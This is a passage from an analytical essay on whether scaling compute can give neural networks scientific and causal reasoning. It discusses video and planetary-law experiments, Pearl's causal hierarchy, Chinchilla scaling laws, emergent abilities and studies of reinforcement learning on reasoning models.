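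The most careful study of scaling, *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026), uses a Rubik's Cube with two squares along each edge. The researchers gave video models a picture of a solved cube and a list of nine moves, and had them generate a video of the moves. Only three of the six faces are visible, so a model has to track the colours of hidden stickers. The researchers trained models with between 20 million and one billion weights on up to eight million videos.

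The largest model showed the correct stickers after 0.3% of the moves early in training, and after 83.7% of them with about 30 times as much compute. It cannot have done this by memorizing whole sequences, because the rules allow about 46 billion lists of nine moves and none of the test lists appeared in training, so it must have learned something general about how moves change the cube. But all the tests started from a solved cube and lasted nine moves, so in Kang and colleagues' terms they were closer to recombination than to extrapolation.

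Guo and colleagues also found that prediction error on videos kept out of training was a poor guide to which models had learned the rules. After training on 1.5 million videos, the billion-weight model had a lower error than one with 70 million weights, but it got the stickers right after only 3.67% of moves, compared with 41% for the smaller model. Most of a video consists of the cube's shape and movement, so a model can predict most of it correctly while getting the colours wrong.

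When the researchers trained a 20-million-weight model to predict both the video and the stickers' colours, its accuracy rose from 31.1% to 67.3%. A 550-million-weight model trained to predict only the video needed about 30 times as much compute to do equally well. As with the planets, though, the researchers already knew which facts mattered when they added the colours to the training.

### What small experiments can say about large models

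These studies give critics of scaling two counterexamples to the claim that enough data and compute will produce general laws whatever the network's design. Training on twenty billion tokens did not give a transformer a usable map of space, while plain coordinates gave it one that it did not have to learn. Training a model on a hundred times more videos did not teach it the law of inertia. These results do not show that neural networks cannot learn laws, since in Liu and colleagues' experiment a network got at least part of the way to Newton's laws with two changes to its inputs and a little noise.

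The changes were also modest. Vafa and colleagues note that earlier researchers had recovered the law of gravity with a neural network by building Newton's laws of motion into it. The assumptions that nearby points are related and that the recent past matters most are much weaker, and would be reasonable for many unknown phenomena. These changes still count as new methods under the definition of scaling alone, but they are far smaller than the new paradigm that Levine thinks is necessary.

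Defenders of scaling can reply that these networks have little in common with the systems people hope will do science. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* warns readers not to confuse Vafa and colleagues' "foundation model" with a large language model. Their network had about 1,600 times fewer weights than GPT-3 and was trained only on coordinates. Newton knew about falling bodies and tides as well as orbits, and he could read other people's ideas about them. Because a language model is trained on text that includes Newton's work, testing whether it recognises when the law of gravity applies matters more than testing whether it can find the law.

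Vafa and colleagues tried this on a small scale with three reasoning models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet, with the sun at the origin, and the strength of the gravitational force at ten of those positions. The models had to supply the other 440 values and were not told that the numbers measured gravitational force.

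The published prompt gives the number 2.908 × 10^−5 for the position (−26.06, −7.01). The squared distance from the sun is 26.06² + 7.01², or about 728, and multiplying the two gives 0.0212. The same calculation for another position, (−26.04, −7.08), also gives 0.0212. Anyone who suspects an inverse-square law can therefore confirm it and calculate the missing numbers. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is about 657, so the number should be near 0.0212/657, or 3.2 × 10^−5. The models' training text certainly included the law, yet most of their predictions were poor.

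This failure is informative but limited evidence, because the test covered only five solar systems and used models from 2025. It would be easy to repeat the test with current models. The test also cannot show whether a language model could discover a law that is not in its training text, which is why some researchers train models only on old texts.

The small networks remain useful because their training data are completely known, so a network that succeeds cannot have memorized someone else's answer. A fairer version of the planetary experiment would add cases the first one left out, such as planets that pull on one another or bodies that fall straight down instead of orbiting. Kepler's ellipses would give errors in these cases that Newton's law would not, so training would favor Newton's law. If a large network trained on such data still failed the force test, the failure would be much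 stronger evidence for premise 2. Even in this experiment, people would have chosen the informative cases for the network. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, treats it as an open question whether a network can learn how the world works from recordings alone or has to act on the world and see what changes.

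## Whether causes can be learned from data alone

Recorded data show what happened, but scientists often need to know what would happen if they changed something. Levine thinks that neural networks cannot work out the effects of such a change from data alone. She writes that they cannot infer what process generated their data, so they cannot establish causes. One of her examples of a misleading correlation is between the number of storks and the number of human births.

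The mathematical theory of causation supports part of this claim by showing that there is a limit to what can be learned from observations alone. But the limit applies to people as well as networks, and the text that language models learn from contains more than observations.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels:

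| Level | Typical question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Association (seeing) | How does observing X change what I should expect of Y? | What does a symptom tell a doctor about a disease? |
| Intervention (doing) | What happens to Y if I set X? | If I take aspirin, will my headache go away? |
| Counterfactual (imagining) | What would Y have been if X had been different? | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? |

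Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl gives the example that sales records alone cannot show how a new price would affect sales, because customers would change their behaviour in response. Researchers write P(Y | X = 1) for the probability of Y in cases where X happens to be 1, and P(Y | do(X = 1)) for its probability when someone intervenes to set X to 1.

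Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, use an invented drug to show how much the answers can differ between levels. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to the disease. With the drug, every resistant patient survives and everyone else dies. Without it, 70% of the resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Doctors give the drug mainly to people with high blood pressure, which only resistant patients develop. The answers are then:

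- Association: 74% of the patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who did not.
- Intervention: if everyone took the drug, 25% would survive, and if nobody took it, 40% would.
- Counterfactual: of the patients who died without the drug, about 2% would have survived with it.

The records make the drug look good because the doctors mostly gave it to patients it would help. A trial that assigned the drug at random would reveal the harm. No trial could directly check whether a patient who died untreated would have survived with the drug, because nobody can go back and treat that patient.

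### Two models with the same observations

Bareinboim and colleagues made up the drug in their example, so they know every cause of survival. A smaller example, with two variables X and Y that can each be 0 or 1, shows the position of a learner who doesn't know the causes.

- Model A: X is a fair coin, and Y copies X 90% of the time.
- Model B: a hidden fair coin, U, sets X, and Y copies U 90% of the time.

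X affects Y in model A but not in model B, where both depend on U. The observations are nevertheless identical:

| Probability | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Observing X = 1 and Y = 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Observing X = 0 and Y = 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Observing X = 1 and Y = 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Observing X = 0 and Y = 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Y = 1 after someone sets X to 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

When someone sets X to 1 in model B, X no longer depends on U. Y still copies U, which is 1 with probability 0.5, so the probability that Y is 1 is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

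A million more observations would only make the estimates of the first four probabilities more precise. More compute would not help either, because the two models fit every possible set of observations equally well. An experiment on X could distinguish them, because they predict different results. Suppose someone thinks A and B equally likely and sets X to 1 twenty times. Each trial multiplies the odds on A by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 if Y is 1, or by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 if Y is 0. If Y is 1 in 18 of the 20 trials, the odds on A become 1.8^18 × 0.2², or about 1,570 to 1.

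Bareinboim and colleagues prove that such cases are typical. Their causal hierarchy theorem shows that for any system with a finite number of variables and no causal loops, there is another that produces exactly the same observations but responds differently to some intervention. The usual construction makes every variable depend on a single hidden cause, as in model B. Experiments also leave counterfactual questions open, except in systems so rare that the probability of drawing one at random is zero.

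Model A illustrates why even experiments are not enough. Suppose X and Y were both 1, and we want to know whether Y would have been 0 if X had been 0. If the copying fails on one occasion in ten, and whether it fails on a given occasion doesn't depend on X, then Y would certainly have been 0, because the copying didn't fail this time. If instead Y has a separate one-in-ten chance of error for each value of X, Y would have been 0 with probability 0.9. Both versions predict the same results for every observation and every experiment on X, so scientists can't tell which is right unless someone finds a way to observe the errors themselves.

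*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) analyses a family of systems made of yes-or-no variables. Even someone with infinite observations of such a system may need a lot more information to predict the results of interventions. The amount grows with the square of the number of variables, so doubling the number of variables roughly quadruples it.

### What assumptions can add

The theorem applies to a learner who starts with no knowledge of the causes. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that it does not rule out causal conclusions from observations, since a few assumptions can be enough. Suppose researchers had recorded which patients were resistant to the disease, and assumed that resistance was the only factor affecting both treatment and survival. If they were right, they could calculate the survival rate if everyone took the drug without running a trial. Among patients who took the drug, all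 of the resistant ones survived and none of the others did. Since a quarter of all patients were resistant, the rate would be 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0 = 25%.

Sometimes an assumption about the form of a relationship is enough to tell cause from effect in data. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of altitude and temperature. One statistical method assumes that effects follow straight lines and that random variation does not follow a bell curve. If both assumptions hold, the method can determine from measurements in different places that altitude affects temperature and not the reverse.

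A neural network's inductive bias can also act as an assumption, but more compute cannot show whether it is true. Bengio and Hu, in *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, warn that many models of the world usually fit the same data, and that a system that relies on only one may be confidently wrong. In the coin example, a learner that assigns equal probability to A and B predicts a 0.7 probability that Y will be 1 after someone sets X to 1. A learner that uses only A predicts 0.9 and has no reason to test A against B.

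Bengio and Hu therefore want AI systems to keep track of several possible explanations and gather data where they are uncertain. They doubt that further scaling will make language models reliable, partly because larger models did worse on some reasoning tests. They still see a use for very large networks, which would draw conclusions from a separate, more compact model of the world.

### Causal knowledge in text

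Language models are also trained on text about causes. An encyclopedia writer who already knows that temperature falls with altitude may state this in an article. Zečević and colleagues call this a "loop hole" in the hierarchy theorem, since the data then contain causal knowledge.

Zečević and colleagues do not think this makes the models capable of causal reasoning. They conjecture that a model answers a causal question correctly only when the fact was in its training text and repeating it was the best way to reduce the training error. Such a model would be a "causal parrot". To prove the conjecture, they would have to identify what produced the causal statements in the training text and show that repeating them gave the lowest error, which they think may be infeasible.

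People also learn most of what they know about causes from other people, so repeating a causal fact is not a failure in itself. A system that only repeats such facts would fail only when it faced a cause that nobody had described. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested whether a system could learn from other people's experiments how to do its own.

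The experiment used five numerical variables whose causal links changed from one episode to the next. An expert program first set each variable in turn and observed the effect on the others. It then received a goal, such as making one variable as large as possible, and changed whichever variable would best achieve it. The researchers trained a network to imitate the expert's actions from records, without the network acting during training.

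In the training records, variable D never affected variable E, even indirectly, but in the hardest tests, changing D was the best way to raise E. The network ran its own experiments, found the new link and used it to get close to the best possible score. Its choices were closer to the expert's strategy than those of simple rules, such as following correlations or repeating whichever action had produced the highest value. Follow-up tests showed that the network had to set the variables itself rather than just observe them.

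Another version had ten variables, and a signal marked the five that mattered in each episode. The network learned to experiment once on each marked variable and ignore the rest, even when the marked set was new to it.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only to predict the next word. It played a text game in which colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. The model could change one feature of an object to make it unique, then see whether picking it up earned the reward. Its prompt contained four example games, in which the deciding feature was always one of two. Chinchilla could identify the deciding feature when it was the third one, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

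These results depend on the system being able to experiment when researchers test it, and on training data that show an expert whose experiments reveal the causal links. The causal structures were also small and had no loops. The network was given one input and one action for each variable, so it never had to decide what the variables were, which can be the hardest part of studying an unknown phenomenon. Lampinen and colleagues add that learning by acting is often more effective than learning from records.

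This is consistent with the hierarchy theorem, because both the expert and the network carried out interventions. But it contradicts a stronger claim by Pearl, quoted by Lampinen and colleagues, that a system which optimises some property of its data without reference to the outside world remains at the level of association. They reply that the results in a scientific paper are still evidence from interventions for someone who only reads the paper. A language model that reads "we set X to 1 twenty times, and Y was 1 eighteen times" has the same evidence about models A and B as the people who did the experiment.

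Duraisamy (2025), in *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery*, grants that scaling can master any pattern in the training data, even a very complex one, but argues that it can learn only correlations. He holds that knowledge of what happens when someone disturbs a system has to come from interaction with the world or with a reliable causal model. He points out that Michael Faraday discovered electromagnetic induction by experiment, before Maxwell's equations existed to deduce it from.

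The argument is right about discoveries of this kind, since no text could have reported the result of an experiment nobody had done. But this does not mean that the network has to do every experiment itself, or that it can learn nothing about interventions from text. Scaling alone is limited by the lack of new experimental results, and a network that can run experiments or receive other people's results can overcome this limit.

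### Tests of language models on causal questions

Zečević and colleagues tested their conjecture on several models. In one set of questions, they asked whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C, using chains of up to ten letters and sometimes changing the order. GPT-3 answered 45% correctly and GPT-4 answered all of them correctly, though the researchers suspect that GPT-4 had seen the questions in training. On another six questions, which used invented words such as "Quab" and "Blaong", GPT-3 got none right and GPT-4 got all six.

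GPT-4 cannot have learned what Quab causes from its training data, so the simplest version of the conjecture does not explain its answers. But the questions stated the causal links, and the model only had to connect them. Finding a link that the questions did not state would be much stronger evidence against the conjecture.

The same limitation affects some newer tests. *METER* (2026) tests causal reasoning about a given context at all three of Pearl's levels. People scored 95.8% on identifying causal relations, 92.8% on interventions and 91.0% on counterfactuals. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 93.5% on the first task. Models generally scored lower on interventions and counterfactuals, though the scores of reasoning models fell less. Model size made almost no difference on the easiest task, where a model with 4 billion weights scored 87.0% and one with 32 billion scored 87.3%. Because the text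 expresses the relations the models must identify, these scores mainly reflect how well the models read.

*The Illusion of What If* (2026) tests models with open-ended counterfactual questions, which require them to follow the consequences of a changed premise through several interacting processes. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first and second both for the coherence of their causal reasoning and for how many of the relevant outcomes they covered. The researchers still judged every model to be far from perfect, and fluent answers did not always contain a consistent chain of causes.

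*Better Think Thrice* (2026) argues that such failures occur because models train only on facts about the world as it is, and so learn only the outcomes that occurred, not the others that were possible. This is true of a table of measurements but less true of books. Historians discuss what would have happened if a battle had gone the other way, and textbooks ask students what would happen to a planet without its sun. Counterfactual questions may be hard for models because good examples are rarer in text, or because an answer requires many correct steps in a row, and neither would be a barrier in principle.

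A stronger test of the parrot conjecture would let the model intervene in an invented system whose rules appear in no text, so that it would have no causal statements about the system to repeat. Models A and B, with their variables renamed, could serve as the first such systems.

### What adapting to change requires

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that keeps making good decisions across a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment, whatever its design and training.

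The coin example can show how decisions reveal such a model. Suppose an agent has to guess Y without seeing X, and wins a point for a correct guess. An experimenter tells the agent that they will force Y to be 0 with probability *q*, and otherwise set X to 1. In model A, the probability that Y is 1 is (1 − *q*) × 0.9, so the agent should guess 1 if *q* is below 4/9 and 0 if it is higher. In model B, the probability is (1 − *q*) × 0.5, so the agent should guess 0 whenever *q* is above zero.

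Anyone who sees the agent switch at *q* can therefore calculate what it expects after someone sets X to 1, which is 0.5/(1 − *q*), or 0.9 if *q* is 4/9. Richens and Everitt's proof uses many such switching points to recover the causal model of everything that affects the agent's success.

The proof needs strong assumptions:

- The agent makes good decisions under every change of a certain kind, to any variable in the environment. These changes include fixing a variable's value, shifting it, and choosing at random between several such changes.
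- The agent knows which change has taken place. Richens and Everitt chose this easier case because anything an agent needs here, it also needs when nobody tells it about the change.
- The agent's decision does not affect the environment. This is true of classifying an image, but not of steering a robot.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves.

The proof also fails in a few finely balanced environments. If the agent makes small mistakes, the recovered model is approximate, and its errors grow in proportion to how much the mistakes reduce the agent's performance. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to make good decisions under such changes.

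One example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. The doctor has to judge who is most at risk without making random decisions to find out. To do this well, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms. An AI system that could replace the doctor on any such ward would need the same knowledge.

Both sides of the dispute over scaling can use this result. Defenders can point out that training across many environments rewards a network for learning causes, since it cannot adapt well without them. Critics can reply that this reward does not help if the training data fit several causal models. Observations of X and Y alone do not determine whether the network should switch at 4/9 or at zero. Richens and Everitt also make this point, and leave open whether current training methods are sufficient.

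The result also does not show that today's language models have causal models, because nobody has shown that they adapt to such a wide range of changes. An agent may need to learn much less for narrower tasks. A follow-up, *General agents contain world models* (2025), proves that an agent that has to optimize only the immediate result of its actions can act perfectly without learning how the environment changes from one state to the next.

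"Learning a causal model" is also used in a weak sense here, to mean that someone could work out the model from the agent's decisions. An enormous table listing the right decision for every change would qualify, just as Block's imaginary machine would pass Turing's test. Researchers would still have to look inside a network to find out whether it calculates with causes.

### Chance, chaos and problems with several solutions

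Levine gives three further reasons why she thinks a network could not predict everything, even with all the data in the universe. She compares such a network to an intellect that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined in 1814, which could calculate the entire future. She calls this intellect data-driven, but Laplace also supposed that it knew all the forces of nature. If it still cannot predict everything, the reason cannot be that it learns from data alone.

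Her first reason is quantum chance. Physicists have an equation for how the probabilities of a particle's possible positions change over time, but they cannot predict where a measurement will find the particle. A network trained on many repetitions of the measurement could learn how often each result occurs, and a physicist could not predict the next result any better. Levine could answer that the physicists' equation also covers experiments they have not yet done. That is an advantage, but it concerns whether networks can learn general laws, and quantum chance is irrelevant to that question.

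Chaos is different because the outcome follows exactly from the starting point. In a chaotic system, such as a pendulum hanging from another pendulum, a tiny difference at the start soon grows large. The same thing happens when a number between 0 and 1 is repeatedly doubled, dropping anything before the decimal point each time. An error of one billionth in the starting number doubles at each step, so after 30 steps it is as large as the whole range. Measuring the start a thousand times more precisely allows only about ten more steps of prediction.

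More compute cannot correct errors in the measurement, and a person who knows the rule has the same difficulty. But chaos need not prevent a learner from finding the rule, because each step is easy to predict.

Levine's last reason is that some inverse problems, which involve inferring a cause from its effects, have more than one solution. If two dice add up to 7, they could have landed in six ways, and no amount of thought will reveal which one occurred. Telling Model A from Model B is the same kind of problem. Levine's own example is whether AI could hear the shape of a drum. Mathematicians showed in 1992 that two drums of different shapes can produce exactly the same frequencies, so no listener can always tell the shape from the sound.

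People solve such problems by getting more information. Someone who also learns that the first die shows one more than the second knows that the dice landed on 4 and 3. A person who wants to know the shape of a drum can look at it, and so can a machine with a camera.

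## What more computing power changes

If two drums make the same sound, no amount of compute can determine from the sound which one is playing. Premise 4 is the broader claim that more compute improves a network's fit to its data without changing the kind of network it is. Whether this is true may depend on how developers use the compute. They can train a larger model, train on more text, let the model reason longer per answer, give it more practice in reinforcement learning, or run many attempts or many agents on the same problem. Researchers have measured the effects of larger models and more text most carefully.

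### The 2022 scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data or its compute. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion weights, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the results:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^a + *B*/*D*^b

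- *L* is the average error per token, the −log *p* that training tries to reduce.
- *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens.
- *E* is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because a writer can continue most sentences in more than one way.
- *A*/*N*^a is the extra error that comes from the model's limited size.
- *B*/*D*^b is the extra error that comes from training it for a limited time on limited text.

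The published constants are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For a model with 10 billion weights, *N*^a is 10^3.4, or about 2,512, so the size term is 406.4/2,512 = 0.162. If the model trains on a trillion tokens, the data term is 410.7/10^3.36 = 0.179, and the total error is 2.03. Making both the model and its data ten times larger divides the size term by 10^0.34, or 2.2, and the data term by 10^0.28, or 1.9, so the total error falls to 1.86.

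That step takes a hundred times the compute. Training a network with *N* weights on *D* tokens requires about 6 × *N* × *D* operations. For each token, every weight needs a multiplication and an addition, plus about four more operations to work out how to change it.

The constants later turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results by reading the colours of the points in a published chart. They found that the fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding the constants had made the fit worse. Their own constants are 1.8172, 482.01 and 2085.43, with exponents of 0.3478 and 0.3658.

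| Constants | Weights and tokens | *E* | Size term | Data term | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2022 | 10 billion, 1 trillion | 1.69 | 0.162 | 0.179 | 2.03 |
| Published in 2022 | 100 billion, 10 trillion | 1.69 | 0.074 | 0.094 | 1.86 |
| Corrected in 2024 | 10 billion, 1 trillion | 1.82 | 0.160 | 0.085 | 2.06 |
| Corrected in 2024 | 100 billion, 10 trillion | 1.82 | 0.072 | 0.037 | 1.93 |

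The correction does not change the general picture. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the sizes of the original models were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but this made no real difference to the results either. The form of the equation is less certain. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a revised law that had lower errors than the 2022 form in most tests. In one test far outside the fitted range, the 2022 form's error was about six times as large, though in another the two forms did almost equally well.

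An error of 2.03 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of e^−2.03, or 13%. A hundred times more compute raises this to 16%, and with the published constants it can never pass 18%. These gains look small because most of the remaining error comes from the writer's freedom to choose words, which no reasoning could remove. The formula also implies that returns diminish from the start. If the next improvement takes ten times as much compute as the last, that fits the formula and doesn't show that the method has stopped working.

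The law covers only text of the kind the model trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues used the error during training as an estimate of the error on new text, which is reasonable because their models were seeing most of the training data for the first time. Since that data all came from the same collection, the formula does not describe out-of-distribution cases, and even a perfect fit would neither support nor weaken premise 2.

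Making good use of more compute also requires more training text. Hoffmann and colleagues give one estimate that the most compute-efficient way to train a model with 10 trillion weights would use 292 trillion tokens, far more than the roughly ten trillion words that developers now use. Developers can reuse text, but *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that each repetition helps less.

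### What a lower error is worth

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their law by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion weights trained on 300 billion tokens, but Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. The two designs were nearly the same, and the main difference was how the developers divided compute between size and data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching to the new division was equivalent to having 1.75 to 4 times as much compute, depending on the scale. So even "scaling alone" involves some research into how to scale. In practice, developers often depart from the law by training a small model on more text, because a small model is cheaper to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

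The comparison also shows roughly what better prediction improves. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher. It scored 92% on US foreign policy, compared with Gopher's 81%, and 46% on college physics, compared with 34%. But it scored lower than Gopher on college mathematics (32%, down from 37%) and formal logic (33%, down from 36%). Guessing among the four answers would give 25%. The tests in single subjects are short, so drops of this size may be chance. Still, lower error plainly did not bring a general improvement in reasoning.

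Researchers disagree about how well the error predicts abilities in general. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a study of 31 language models in which prediction error had a correlation of about −0.95 with scores on 12 tests, so models that predicted text better almost always scored higher. *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025), however, reports that as two families of models grew, their error on MMLU questions fell smoothly but their accuracy hardly changed. The models became more confident without being right more often. On arithmetic, both measures improved. Chinchilla and many later models did much better on MMLU, so the flat scores aren't a general rule, but they show that a falling error doesn't guarantee progress on a particular task. Similarly, the video models trained on a Rubik's Cube could have a lower error on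 the whole video but track the stickers worse.

Abilities that seem to appear suddenly would challenge premise 4 more directly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models don't. They concluded that such abilities could not be predicted by extrapolating from small models, and that further scaling might produce more of them.

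In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and others replied that the jumps came from how researchers scored answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right 60% of the time will give a correct answer 0.6% of the time. At 80% per token, the figure is 11%, and at 95% it is 60%. Accuracy per token improves steadily, but the share of correct answers stays near zero and then rises sharply.

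This explains some of the jumps, though probably not all. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes work by Du and colleagues, who plotted test scores against prediction error instead of model size. On some tasks, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the error fell below a certain value and then began to rise, even with a scoring method that gives partial credit. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, likewise finds that continuous scoring smooths out some jumps and leaves others. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve at a given difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers. On this task, adding layers lets the network carry out a procedure that a smaller network could not, however long it trained.

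In the network that learned modular addition, longer training replaced memorised answers with a general procedure. Together with the results on layers, this shows that more compute sometimes changes the kind of fit, so premise 4 is false as a universal claim. But nobody can yet predict which procedures will appear, and defenders of scaling who expect scientific reasoning to be among them are relying more on hope than on the scaling law.

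### Two readings of reasoning models

Since late 2024, developers have put much more compute into reinforcement learning and generating long answers, so the success of reasoning models may come mainly from the extra compute, as defenders of scaling would hope, or from the new training method, as Levine would expect.

In mathematics and programming, the training program samples several solutions to each problem and scores each one 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. It then changes the weights to make the successful solutions more likely. If every solution fails, they all score 0, and the scores provide no basis for favoring one over another.

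A model therefore has to solve a problem occasionally before this kind of training can teach it to solve the problem reliably. If it succeeds on average once in a thousand attempts, eight attempts have a 0.8% chance of including a success, while a thousand have a 63% chance. More compute allows more attempts, which can produce a success for the model to learn from, but it cannot help with a problem that the model never solves.

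### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether reinforcement learning teaches models new ways of reasoning or makes them better at using what they already had. They tested models, most with 7 billion to 32 billion weights, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning problems before and after the training. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. A model with probability *p* of solving a problem in one attempt has a 1 − (1 − *p*)^k chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts.

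An invented example with two problems shows why the number of attempts matters.

| Model | Chance of solving problem 1 | Chance of solving problem 2 | Average with one attempt | Average with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model looks far better with one attempt, but the original model does better with 256. With that many attempts, the original almost always solves both problems at least once, while the trained model can no longer solve the second problem.

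Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with a single attempt, but their base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about nine percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The base models could also solve nearly all the problems that their trained versions could.

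Lucky guesses do not explain the result. The researchers read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved in a school mathematics set, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems. The pattern was the same in programming, where guessing would hardly ever work because a solution has to pass a series of tests.

Distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger model, had a different effect. A distilled model solved more problems than its base model, no matter how many attempts each was given. The stronger model's solutions gave it new material, whereas reinforcement learning gave the other models only grades for their own work.

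The comparison makes the base models look more useful than they would be in research, because one correct solution among 256 helps only someone who can recognise it. Yue and colleagues had the answers, but scientists working on an open question don't. For them, a model that is right nine times in ten would be much more useful than one that is right once in a hundred, even if the second could in principle solve more problems.

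Yue and colleagues also left open whether much more reinforcement learning would change the result. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 models trained by reinforcement learning with the models they started from, which could already reason at length. Every test limits the number of tokens in an answer, so part of a gain may come from finishing in time. When the limit was tight, finishing accounted for 82% of the change in scores. When the original models had enough tokens to finish, the trained models were right more often. The trained models rarely solved problems that the original models had got wrong in all eight tries. Such problems added at most 2.1 percentage points, after subtracting those that only the original models solved.

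Even that figure may be too high. Yang examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and just 3.5% of them held up after more attempts or a reading of the solutions. However, the models had at most 32 billion weights, and Yang cites an earlier study that reported that prolonged training increased the number of solvable problems.

Yang's physics results are the most relevant to science. Of the answers that five of the original models finished, 85% to 91% were correct on a standard set of mathematics problems, but only 21% to 56% were correct on the physics problems. Yang points out that someone solving a physics problem must first choose the governing principle and decide which effects matter, and careful algebra cannot correct a wrong choice. In a small experiment, Yang tried five ways of helping an 8-billion-weight model with this first step during training. None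 clearly did better than ordinary reinforcement learning on new problems.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a base model with 4 billion weights, which solved 10% of 120 hard competition problems in one attempt, with a trained version that solved 19.3%. They then let the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's choice whenever the two models' preferred next tokens differed. This happened for only about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with the word "Alright" alone recovered 35%.

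Borrowing only 4% of the tokens can still have a large effect, because each one changes the text that the base model continues from, and one decision early in a proof can determine everything after it. The combined answers were also almost twice as long as the base model's own. Zhang and colleagues also tested a simpler explanation, that reinforcement learning only makes a model favour the answers that were already most likely. They adjusted the base model's sampling to do this and found no consistent gain on the competition problems. So the training did improve decisions at a few points, even though the base model could write nearly everything else.

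Other researchers think the answer depends on the problem. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning mostly selects among existing abilities on problems the base model already solves, but may produce new behaviour on problems slightly too hard for it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model when the training follows a curriculum.

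Reasoning models do not prove that compute alone is enough, but these studies also raise a problem for critics of scaling. If reinforcement learning adds little, as some critics stress, then the base models could already produce correct solutions, and they must have learned to do so mostly by predicting text.

None of these studies covers the largest systems, whose developers use far more reinforcement learning and don't publish comparisons with the base model. Some of those systems have produced new mathematical proofs, such as OpenAI's result on the unit distance problem. A base model might also find such a proof with enough attempts, but nobody has shown this.

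### Larger models and longer answers in scientific work

Song, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, tested whether larger models and longer reasoning also help with research. For their Scientific Discovery Evaluation, specialists in biology, chemistry, materials and physics divided projects that interested them into 43 kinds of task, such as planning how to make a molecule. They collected 1,125 questions about these tasks. Models also worked on eight whole projects, proposing hypotheses and revising them after seeing the results of simulations or other calculations.

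Models did worse on these questions than on ordinary science tests. The best scores ranged from 60% in chemistry and physics to 75% in materials, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 86% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult general science questions. The difference may be partly because Song and colleagues wrote harder questions, deliberately including some tasks that people cannot do without tools. The variation between tasks is more informative, because it shows how poorly a single score describes a model. GPT-5 scored 85% on planning the synthesis of molecules but 23% on working out a molecule's structure from nuclear magnetic resonance measurements.

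Training for reasoning helped. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 share a base model, but R1, which reasons at length, did better in all four fields. When the models judged whether a molecule met a set of rules for oral drugs, reasoning raised the score from 65% to 100%. Larger versions of GPT-5 also did better than smaller ones.

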